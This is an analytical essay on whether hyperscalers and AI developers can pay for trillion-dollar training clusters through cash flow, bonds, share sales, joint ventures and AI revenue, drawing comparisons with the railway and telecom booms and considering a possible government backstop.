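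In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, as IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports. It also paid a $5.2 billion fine from a 2018 European Commission case. Without this unusual payment, its free cash flow would still have been nearly $4 billion negative.

Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). If its business brings in $42.3 billion, as it did in the third quarter, it will be short by $21 billion to $31 billion. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that analysts expect negative free cash flow until the quarter ending in September 2027.

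Lenders often compare a company's net debt, meaning its debt minus its cash, with its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If they would accept net debt of twice those earnings, Alphabet could find about $503 billion by borrowing and spending its savings. Its operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter, or about $162 billion a year. Depreciation ran at about $27 billion a year in the first half, which brings yearly earnings to roughly $190 billion and the net debt limit to $380 billion. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* puts Alphabet's net cash at $123.2 billion after counting leases as debt, and it could spend that too before reaching the limit.

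A ratio of one gives $313 billion, and a ratio of three gives $693 billion. Alphabet could afford the interest, since $380 billion of debt at an assumed 5% would cost $19 billion a year, about an eighth of operating income. But Alphabet can use this money only once, whereas operating cash arrives every year.

There are two reasons to treat the $503 billion with care. First, Alphabet's cash and securities, which totalled $265.1 billion at the end of September, had grown since the spring by much more than the cash Alphabet had set aside. Part of the total probably consists of shares that had risen in price and could fall again. Second, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. Some of these will be for data centres already in its capex plans, so the two can't simply be added together, but a lender would want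 to know about them.

Amazon has almost the same operating cash flow as Alphabet but much less room to take on debt. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* puts its net debt at $157.7 billion, including leases. If lenders allowed each company net debt of twice its yearly operating cash flow, a somewhat stricter test, Alphabet could find about $460 billion and Amazon about $180 billion. At its current rate of outflow, Amazon would use up the $180 billion in a little over four years, or sooner if capex rises as Jassy expects.

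### Bonds, separate companies and private credit

The simplest way for a hyperscaler to borrow is to sell bonds backed by the whole company. If a data centre doesn't earn enough to cover its costs, the company can still pay bondholders from its advertising or shopping revenue. Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in November 2025, more than $30 billion in February 2026, and then about $11 billion in sterling and Swiss francs, according to Mint's *Alphabet's AI Push*. Over the first nine months of 2026 it borrowed about $85 billion before subtracting repayments.

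The five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, issued $121 billion of US bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, according to Bank of America. Alphabet alone has now raised the equivalent of about 70% of that total in nine months, though its figure includes foreign bonds and other kinds of debt.

Most of this debt is investment grade, meaning rating agencies consider default unlikely. Many pension funds and insurers hold mainly such bonds, and they limit how much they lend to one company or industry. In October 2025, JPMorgan put companies tied to AI at 14% of its index of US investment-grade bonds, a larger share than banks. A fund worried about holding too much of one industry's debt may turn down a new bond even if it is confident the borrower will repay. This limits borrowing in a way that the ratio of debt to earnings doesn't capture.

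A company can get round part of this limit by having somebody else borrow. Meta did so in October 2025 for Hyperion, its large data centre in Louisiana. It set up a joint venture in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture pays for about $27 billion of buildings, power, cooling and network connections, and raised most of the money by selling bonds to investors such as the asset manager PIMCO. Meta rents the finished site from the venture, which uses the rent to pay the bondholders.

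Meta's leases initially run for only four years, with options to extend, while the bonds run for more than two decades. To reassure the lenders, Meta promised to make a payment if it left within the first 16 years of operation and the site had lost too much value. The venture owes the debt, and it doesn't appear as borrowing in Meta's accounts, but Meta bears much of the risk. Lenders charged about 6.6%, roughly a percentage point more than Meta pays on its own long-term bonds, so Meta was in effect paying extra to keep the debt off its books and to be able to leave early.

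The arrangement suits buildings better than chips. A data centre's shell and power lines may be useful for decades, and another tenant could take them over. Chips lose value much faster, and the $27 billion doesn't cover them. At Colossus 2's price per unit of computing power, the 3.7 million H100-equivalents planned for Hyperion would cost about $118 billion, so the joint venture would cover less than a quarter of that.

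Some lenders do accept chips as security. In 2025, xAI arranged for a separate company to borrow money, buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI. This lending is riskier because the rent has to repay the loan before newer chips make the old ones hard to rent out.

Much of the money for such deals comes from private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with a borrower, without a bank or the public bond market. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. It expected large technology companies to pay about $1.4 trillion of that from their own cash, and private credit to supply $800 billion. Private lenders can quickly agree to large loans on unusual terms, but they publish little, so outsiders can't easily tell how many loans depend on the same few tenants.

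The debt market shows signs of strain, but more for some companies than others. Amazon's quarterly interest bill rose from $538 million to $1.7 billion in one year, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera* (2026), though that is only 6% of its operating income. CNA reports that the price of insurance against default has risen for much of the AI industry, but Microsoft's remains the lowest among the largest technology companies.

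Oracle faces a tighter limit than the four companies in the table. It builds data centres for OpenAI, has much less cash coming in than they do, and began 2026 with a credit rating only two steps above junk. In December 2025, Blue Owl stayed out of a $10 billion data centre planned for Oracle in Michigan. Oracle said its development partner had chosen a different investor, so the project had lost a possible lender but had not failed. Oracle is still solvent and still building, but in October 2026 it promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI until the end of its 2030 financial year. That would pay for about half a gigawatt at the current $38 billion per gigawatt. Oracle expects its capex to peak in this financial year and the next.

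### Selling shares

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, which makes this the safest way to raise money. New shares cost the existing owners more than debt does, because the new shareholders own part of all future profits. Semafor describes hyperscalers moving from spending their own cash to borrowing, and then to selling shares.

In June 2026, Alphabet launched its first straight share sale since 2005. It planned to raise $80 billion: $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, $30 billion through banks, and $40 billion by selling shares gradually on the stock market. The total grew to about $85 billion, the largest stock offering ever according to *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). By the end of September, Alphabet had received about $62 billion.

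The whole sale was large for the stock market but came to only 2% of Alphabet's value. The company was worth about $4.3 trillion at the roughly $350 a share that Berkshire paid. Raising $1 trillion this way would mean selling shares worth nearly a quarter of the company, probably at a falling price.

insider.gr's *Alphabet* quotes the analyst Adam Crisafulli, who took the sale as bad news. If one of the most profitable businesses in history can't pay for AI out of its own operations, he asked, who can? But The Tech Portal's *Google's parent Alphabet confirms $80Bn equity raise plan for AI expansion* (2026) notes that Alphabet had over $126 billion in liquid assets when it announced the plan. It sold shares while it still had plenty of savings and investors liked the price, which looks more like preparation than distress. The sale does show that Alphabet expected to need more than its cash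 flow and a comfortable amount of debt would provide.

Meta is getting ready to do the same. It will create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, and says one reason is to raise capital. Meta could then sell investors part of its future profits without its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, losing control. The obstacle to selling shares was partly the risk to his control, rather than a lack of buyers.

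AI developers depend far more on selling shares because they have no advertising or cloud business to fund them. In January and February 2026, three of them announced about $160 billion of new investment: $20 billion for xAI, $30 billion for Anthropic and $110 billion for OpenAI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February, which gave xAI access to the money SpaceX could raise. These sums, all raised by loss-making companies, are several times Carey's 2018 ceiling on the cost of the private sector's largest experiment.

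The headline amounts overstate the new money, however. OpenAI's $110 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on conditions that OpenAI had yet to meet. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power and chips to OpenAI, so some of what they invest comes back to them as sales. In the formula, Amazon's purchase of OpenAI shares counts as other investment for Amazon and new shares for OpenAI, so adding up the two companies' budgets without subtracting it would count the same dollars twice.

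These cross-holdings also mean that a fall in one company's share price can hurt another company. Alphabet owns part of SpaceX, and when SpaceX's stock fell in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's profit fell too. That paper loss took no cash out of Alphabet. But a lower share price makes it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money by selling stock, and its shareholders would get less for their shares if they needed cash.

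A stock market listing widens the pool of buyers to pension funds, index funds and small investors, but it also lets investors reprice the company every day. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its third-quarter results, their worst day ever, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Amazon's shares also fell after it reported its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years. "Operations generated plenty of cash but their capex just absolutely swallowed it," said Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors. Investors who object to the spending can't stop a profitable company from building, but they raise the cost of its next share sale.

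### Railways, telecoms and a sudden stop

A company now raises and spends in a year a sum that Carey thought only a state could find. Amazon's capex for 2026 is larger than the $200 billion that Carey set as the US government's limit for a single experiment, although Amazon is spreading that money across warehouses and many data centres rather than spending it on one training run.

Private investors have also funded construction that took an even larger share of an economy. By the usual estimates, railway building in Britain took close to 7% of national income in 1847. Investors rushed to buy railway shares in the 1840s and paid for them in instalments, so a company could start building with a fraction of the money and call for the rest later. Parliament approved the routes and gave companies the power to buy land, but it didn't pay for the lines.

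The four hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026 equals about 2.3% of annual US output of roughly $32 trillion. Some of that money goes to sites abroad, so the share spent in the United States is lower. If the United States invested 7% of its output, as Britain did in its railways, it would spend more than $2 trillion a year. A country can evidently invest that share of its output in a new technology for a short time without state funding.

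But as the instalments fell due, many shareholders couldn't pay, and a financial panic in October 1847 made credit scarce. Railway shares lost well over half their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved. The government relaxed the limits on the Bank of England to calm the panic, but it didn't take over the railways. An act of 1844 allowed the state to buy new lines after 21 years, but no government used it. Britain nationalized its railways only in 1948, for reasons that had little to do with paying for the original network.

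US telephone and internet companies went through something similar after Congress opened their industry to more competition in 1996. They borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic that they expected to grow very fast. By 2000 their capital spending was a little over 1% of US output. Then lenders stopped funding them, and the industry's investment roughly halved within three years. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt in 2002. Other private companies bought the cables cheaply and used them.

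Both cases support the claim that private money can pay for enormous projects, but they also show that it can disappear within a year or two. They give little support to the idea that the state then takes over construction. Instead, work slowed, the weaker companies failed, and stronger ones bought what was left.

The hyperscalers are in a better position than the railway and telecoms companies were, because they had very profitable businesses before they started building for AI. If nobody would lend to Alphabet or buy its shares, it would still have about $135 billion a year for capex after dividends and payments on share awards, against the $200 billion it is spending now. Its savings could cover the $65 billion gap for about four years, if they held their value and Alphabet stopped buying other companies. Oracle and the AI developers would have to cut back much sooner. If outside funding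 suddenly stopped, a few rich companies would probably keep building while most of the others looked for a buyer.

AI investors are worse off than railway and fibre investors in how quickly their equipment loses value. A railway cutting can serve trains for a century and unused fibre can still be used when demand catches up, whereas a chip loses over a quarter of its value in a year at the rate Cottier and colleagues use. If customers arrive five years late, the chips will be nearly worthless and investors will have to pay again to replace them.

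### One company and a trillion dollars

The forecast cost of the largest cluster in 2030 ranges from about $200 billion to $1 trillion. Alphabet or Amazon could pay for a cluster at the low end with one year of capital spending at the 2026 rate, if it built nothing else. A $1 trillion cluster would be much harder to pay for.

Suppose Alphabet built one over three years and also kept spending $200 billion a year on everything else, such as data centres for its cloud customers. It would need $1.6 trillion. The table shows how much it could pay without selling shares in two cases. In the first, operating cash flow and earnings stay at today's level. In the second, both grow 25% a year, somewhat more slowly than Alphabet's operating cash flow grew in the first half of 2026. In both cases, lenders accept net debt of twice yearly earnings.

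| Over three years | No growth | 25% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $510 billion | $810 billion |
| Dividends and payments on share awards | −$104 billion | −$104 billion |
| Borrowing and savings | $503 billion | $865 billion |
| Total | $909 billion | $1,571 billion |
| Shortfall against $1.6 trillion | $691 billion | $29 billion |

Without growth, Alphabet would have to sell shares worth about 16% of the company at the price Berkshire paid. If it instead cancelled all its other building and devoted everything to the cluster, it would be $91 billion short, not much more than the share sale it launched in 2026. But that would fit Belfield's phrase "betting the company" well, because Alphabet would have no new capacity for its cloud customers, no savings and no room to borrow.

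With 25% growth, Alphabet would have almost enough money. These figures exclude spending on acquisitions and interest on the new debt, which could reach $37 billion a year at 5%. They also depend on lenders being willing to put hundreds of billions of dollars into one company whose largest asset wears out in about five years. A joint venture like Hyperion's could hold some of the debt instead of Alphabet, but lenders would still rely on Alphabet to pay the rent.

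Amazon would find it harder to pay for the cluster. Three years of operating cash flow at today's level would total about $505 billion, and under the stricter test it could borrow about $180 billion. Even if it spent all of that on the cluster, it would be more than $300 billion short.

The growth rate matters more than any other number in the table. It adds about $660 billion to what Alphabet could spend, while raising the accepted debt ratio from two to three would add only $190 billion in the case without growth. Lenders also use growth to decide what ratio to accept. A company would find it much easier to borrow for its next cluster if it could show that the last one was paying for itself. Otherwise, lenders might not accept even a ratio of two.

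## Whether AI revenue can pay for the next cluster

A company might pay for one enormous cluster from its savings, but it needs revenue to pay for a series of them. If each cluster makes a profit, investors have both the money and a reason to fund a larger one. Private funding then has no fixed limit, and comparing a rising cost with a company's present budget, as Carey did in 2018, gives the wrong answer.

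Aschenbrenner thinks AI revenue has covered the cost of clusters so far. By his figures, the cluster behind GPT-4 cost $500 million, and AI soon brought Microsoft and OpenAI billions of dollars a year. He also points out that spending has to come before revenue, because a company orders chips long before it can sell anything made with them. A developer that spends far more than it earns may therefore be growing normally or heading for bankruptcy, and its accounts can look much the same in both cases for a year or two.

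### What a trillion dollars has to earn

A cluster pays for itself if its yearly earnings, after running costs, repay the money that built it and give investors a return on whatever they haven't yet got back. With equal earnings every year, the condition is the same as for a mortgage payment:

yearly earnings after running costs ≥ C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

C is the cost of the cluster, r the yearly return that investors want, and n the number of years the cluster stays useful. If a $1 trillion cluster stays useful for five years and investors want a 10% return, it has to earn $100 billion ÷ 0.379, or about $264 billion a year.

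| Return investors want | Cluster useful for five years | Cluster useful for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $264 billion a year | $402 billion a year |
| 15% | $298 billion a year | $438 billion a year |

The life of the chips matters far more than the return. Raising the return from 10% to 15% adds $34 billion a year, while shortening the chips' life by two years adds $138 billion. A 10% return is a modest assumption for an AI developer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5%, and shareholders usually expect more than lenders do.

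The building outlasts the chips, so its cost can be spread over more years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost. If the other 20% lasts 20 years, the $264 billion falls to about $235 billion. But if the cluster stands idle for a year after investors have paid for it, the figure rises to $290 billion.

Revenue has to be much larger than this, because it also pays for everything else the developer does. Electricity is a small part, at about $14 billion a year for the 26 GW cluster that $1 trillion buys at today's prices. Revenue also has to cover staff and the computing used to serve customers and run experiments, many of which fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including some $5 billion on research, most of it for work other than the final training runs of released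 models.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over the first nine months of 2026. That implies computing costs of about $18.8 billion, or 56% of revenue. Anthropic's operating profit over the second and third quarters was only $407 million, so it had little room to spend more. If a developer with the same mix of costs did all its computing on the trillion-dollar cluster, it would need revenue of roughly $490 billion a year.

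### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic filed its results with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures reached the press through unnamed sources or investor presentations.

| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
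| Operating loss, including share-based pay | $0.57 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Source | company filing, unaudited | unnamed sources and investor presentation |

Anthropic's revenue for the quarter works out to about $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections.

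The revenue gap between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Reported figures for OpenAI's run rate also differ. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion, but OpenAI told investors that month that it was about $50 billion.

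Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is mostly an accounting effect. Its notes convert into shares, so they count as a larger liability when the company becomes more valuable, even though it pays out no cash. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026).

OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025, and in September of that year the press reported that it expected to burn $115 billion in total through 2029. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. On these newer figures, it will have used $93 billion of the $115 billion by the end of 2027.

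OpenAI expects revenue to triple in 2027, to $105 billion. If it starts the year at a run rate of $50 billion and grows steadily, it would need a run rate of about $190 billion by December to hit that target. After two flat months, that growth looks very optimistic, although OpenAI says its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter.

### What they have promised to pay

Both developers have committed to spend far more on computing than their present revenue. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, the press reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030. It hoped for revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. Even that much revenue would fall well short of the $490 billion a year that a trillion-dollar cluster would require.

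Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion and expects to incur about half of that before the end of 2030 (The National, *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO*, 2026). Nearly all of the commitments are for computing. Tully finds that 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's seven main contracts is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay that share even if it doesn't use the capacity.

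The half due by 2030 comes to about $105 billion a year. To keep computing at 56% of revenue, Anthropic's revenue would have to average $186 billion a year over the period, which means growing about 50% a year. The stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If all of those payments were also due by 2030, revenue would have to grow about 70% a year. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, but such growth is much harder to sustain as a company gets larger.

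Paying for clusters well below a trillion dollars out of AI revenue already looks feasible. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year, with 56% going on computing, would pay for about $140 billion of data centres on the 10%, five-year terms. That is nearly three times the cost of Colossus 2, and more than the $100 billion cluster that Aschenbrenner thinks will probably be enough for AGI. But the $140 billion would have to cover all of Anthropic's computing, including the chips that serve customers, so the company couldn't spend it all on a single training cluster.

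### The $100 billion forecast

Aschenbrenner forecast AI revenue by extending a very short trend. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue run rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. He reasoned that if the rate kept doubling every six months, it would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. The $100 billion figure was for a big technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, and he called it a very naive extrapolation.

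No company is known to have reached the forecast revenue by mid-2026. Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), a little under half the forecast. The large technology companies are harder to check because they seldom report AI revenue separately. Microsoft did so in January 2025, when it put its AI run rate at $13 billion, up 175% in a year. At that growth rate, it would have reached about $59 billion by mid-2026. Some of that would be rent from OpenAI, so adding the two companies' AI revenue would count some of the same money twice.

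An error of a factor of two is small for a quantity that was doubling every few months. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 20% a quarter, less than half its latest rate, it would pass $100 billion a year in mid-2027, about a year later than predicted.

He also gave an example of how revenue might reach $100 billion. If a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paid subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that would bring in $140 billion a year. His number of buyers was close to what OpenAI has now. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of OpenAI's weekly users. But OpenAI's whole revenue run rate, including business sales, comes to only about $42 a month per paying customer.

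Amazon and Alphabet each planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026 without waiting for the $100 billion revenue milestone, although some of that spending isn't for AI. So investors were more willing to pay before seeing the revenue than Aschenbrenner assumed, and they have more to lose if it comes late.

### How much office work would pay for it

Aschenbrenner claims that automating a fraction of white-collar work would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster, based on wages of tens of trillions of dollars a year. Even at a cautious $20 trillion, $264 billion is only 1.3% of those wages.

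That calculation leaves out the developer's other costs, and it assumes an employer would pay as much for the AI as for the worker. An employer has little reason to switch unless the AI is cheaper. If the developer could charge a quarter of the wage, it would have to automate work that now costs $2 trillion, about a tenth of the total, to earn $490 billion. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of the wage, it would need to automate about a quarter of all white-collar work without losing the customers to rivals.

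His claim holds if AI can replace workers on that scale, but the "fraction" is a large one. Employers would also have to make the change within the cluster's five useful years, and most would have to do so early.

Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that he is unsure about this. Earlier technologies were slow to raise productivity because companies had to reorganise their work around them, and he thinks AI that falls short of AGI may have the same problem. He expects the problem to ease once an AI can join a company like a new colleague. If he's right, revenue could grow slowly for some years and then jump, which could make loans hard to repay if they came due before the jump.

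### Price cuts, copies and borrowed demand

Competition could keep prices low even if AI is very useful. OpenAI regained momentum in 2026 partly through aggressive price cuts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. If a task sells for $1 and uses 50 cents of computing, halving the price eliminates the profit, and new customers can't restore it unless the developer also cuts the cost of each task.

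So far OpenAI seems to have managed this. Its adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% in the third quarter. The flat run rate in October and November is consistent with a price cut that extra use only just offset, though outsiders can't check that.

Rivals can also copy some of a large training run's results by training a cheaper model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Customers can then download open models, which developers publish for anyone to run, and adapt them. According to ynet, Pinterest told investors that doing this had cut the cost of some operations by more than 92%.

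Copying a model hurts the company that trained it more than the owner of the cluster, because the owner can rent its chips to whoever has the customers, including the copier. Lenders to a developer want to know how long it can charge more for a new model than imitators charge for theirs. If it can do so for only a few months, it has to earn back its training costs in that time.

Money circulating between chip makers and AI developers makes demand harder to judge. Anthropic raised $107 billion when it went public, including $26 billion raised privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These companies all make chips or run data centres, so some of the money may return to them as sales, as it does with OpenAI's investors.

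This doesn't inflate Anthropic's own revenue, which comes from its customers, but some of those customers may also be paying with investors' money. Axios' *AI concentration is everywhere*, citing the data firm PitchBook, reports that AI firms received more than half of the venture capital invested in 2025. Start-ups spend some of their venture capital on AI models, so developers would lose those sales if the funding stopped.

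Anthropic's customer list suggests that most of the demand is sturdier than that. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Companies of that size can cut their AI budgets, but they don't depend on venture capital to pay for AI. Existing customers also spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago, which is evidence against slow adoption, at least among firms that have already started.

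### Whether revenue can keep up until 2030

The record so far favors the optimists. In late 2025 Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, according to Tully. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion of it. thezvi takes this as a sign that the business can fund itself. He calls its revenue projections modest in many ways and offers to bet against anyone who thinks them impossible.

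He has in mind the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who doesn't believe there is "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet them. Despite his figures, Tully worries that Anthropic has fixed its costs for years ahead while its sales remain uncertain. Growth did slow in the third quarter, from more than 140% to 47%, and Anthropic returned to a small operating loss.

Forecasts of how much revenue the whole AI industry will need differ widely. The consultancy Bain estimated in September 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing they expected to use, and that they would fall $800 billion short. Two months later JPMorgan put the revenue needed for a 10% return at about $650 billion a year. Much of the difference arises because Bain assumed that cloud companies would keep capital spending at its usual share of revenue, which is a stricter test than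 whether investors make money.

If three quarters of the $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend on building in 2026 goes on AI, that investment has to earn about $144 billion a year for five years. Each further year of building at that rate adds another $144 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year before paying any of their other costs. The hyperscalers can also earn a return in other ways. Meta, for example, can use AI to sell more advertising, and that income is not reported as AI revenue.

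To support a trillion-dollar cluster by late 2030, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 64% a year for four years. Very few companies have grown that fast from such a size. Nvidia's revenue grew faster, from $61 billion to about $216 billion in two financial years, but Nvidia was selling chips to the companies whose revenue is in question. The growth Anthropic needs to meet its existing commitments is more plausible, and it seems AI revenue could comfortably pay for a cluster of $100 billion or $200 billion before 2030.

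The more immediate danger is that an AI company orders too much computing too soon. Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that sales may not keep up with the cost of computing, and that training a model could eventually cost $100 billion. Suppose Anthropic signs computing contracts for 2028 expecting its revenue to double every year. It would expect $272 billion in revenue that year and commit 56% of it, about $154 billion, to computing. If revenue grew by 50% a year instead, it would reach $153 billion, and the computing bill would take all of it.

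Anthropic would still have to pay for staff and other costs, perhaps $67 billion a year, out of its savings. Tully expected the savings to exceed $200 billion after the share sale, enough to cover these costs for about three years. OpenAI has much less room for such a mistake. It set out to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round, cut the target to $20 billion, and in December was still struggling to find enough investors, ynet reports.

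## What happens when private money falls short

OpenAI responded to weak demand for its shares by asking investors for less, and a developer that can't raise enough for a cluster could build a smaller one. Cost would force a government project only if developers couldn't deal with a funding gap in this or any other way, including with limited government help that leaves them in charge.

### Building more slowly

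In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated how fast training could grow once developers stopped raising their budgets. He estimated that the largest training systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and that the Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If the cost kept growing at that rate, about 2.35 times a year, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the 2028 price was borderline plausible, but doubted anyone would pay the 2030 price unless AI had become much more capable by then.

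The computing power of the largest systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, mostly because developers were spending more. Each year a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, so growth would slow to that rate if spending levelled off. Nesov expected a 2,000-fold increase in computing power between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until 2050. In the discussion under his post, he allowed for some growth in spending and moved that date to about 2045.

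A company could also become able to afford the $770 billion system of 2030 by waiting. If the price fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would be about $140 billion by 2035. A government that feared China would build the system first might refuse to wait, but its motive would then be security.

Nesov presents the slowdown as what would happen if AI fails to become a transformative commercial success, not as his main forecast. He thinks it would bankrupt many AI and cloud companies or make them irrelevant, possibly sparing Google, and that investment would later recover from a lower level. He doesn't predict that a government would take over the buildout.

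His 2028 price now looks easier to afford, since Amazon and Alphabet each plan to spend well over $140 billion on capex in 2026, though that spending is spread across many sites. Private money is more likely to fall short at his 2030 price.

OpenAI has already cut back in this way. Its commitments came to $175 billion a year in November 2025, but the plan it gave investors three months later called for about $120 billion a year. The two figures may not cover exactly the same things, but OpenAI apparently lowered its planned spending by almost a third, and no government made up the difference.

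A slowdown in compute growth wouldn't prove that money had run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because bigger clusters take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, but sites of more than a gigawatt usually take years. The article expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that much of it will be running at the start of 2028. A government that paid for a site would face the same construction times.

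### Sharing the cost

Companies can also pool their money. xAI did so by joining SpaceX, and Anthropic and Cursor use part of Colossus 2 without owning it. Three developers could split the cost of a $1 trillion cluster and take turns using it. Each would pay about $333 billion and have the whole cluster for about 120 days a year, enough for one very large training run.

Developers that took turns training on shared chips would need other chips to serve their customers, and they would have to agree on who trained first. The developer third in line would wait eight months while its rivals released better models. Competition law might also prevent the arrangement, but a government could waive it at almost no cost to taxpayers.

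Foreign governments already supply some of the money through sovereign wealth funds, which invest state money. Abu Dhabi's MGX was a founding investor in Stargate, the data centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Singapore's GIC helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. In a July 2025 message to staff that *Wired* published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it.

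These funds together own well over $10 trillion, though they have already invested most of it elsewhere. Their stakes count against the last premise of the cost argument, which is that the state takes charge if it pays. Singapore helped fund Anthropic's growth but doesn't run the company's research. The US government could block such investments to limit foreign influence, but it would then be helping to create the funding gap.

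### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In 2025 OpenAI asked the US government for help several times. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Altman (Warren, 2026), the requests began in March, when the company recommended tax credits, loans and other support for firms building AI infrastructure. On 27 October it wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which refunds 35% of what companies invest in making chips in the United States. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted Congress to extend the credit to data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. The company also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment.

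Nine days later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in a public interview with the *Wall Street Journal* that she hoped an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and perhaps government would help pay for chips. When the interviewer asked what government might do, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." She added that OpenAI had nothing to announce. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025) has a transcript.

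Friar explained that a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same amount of its own money. With $10 billion of its own money, a developer can build a $33 billion cluster if lenders cover 70% of the project, or a $100 billion cluster if a guarantee persuades them to cover 90%. The government pays nothing unless the borrower defaults.

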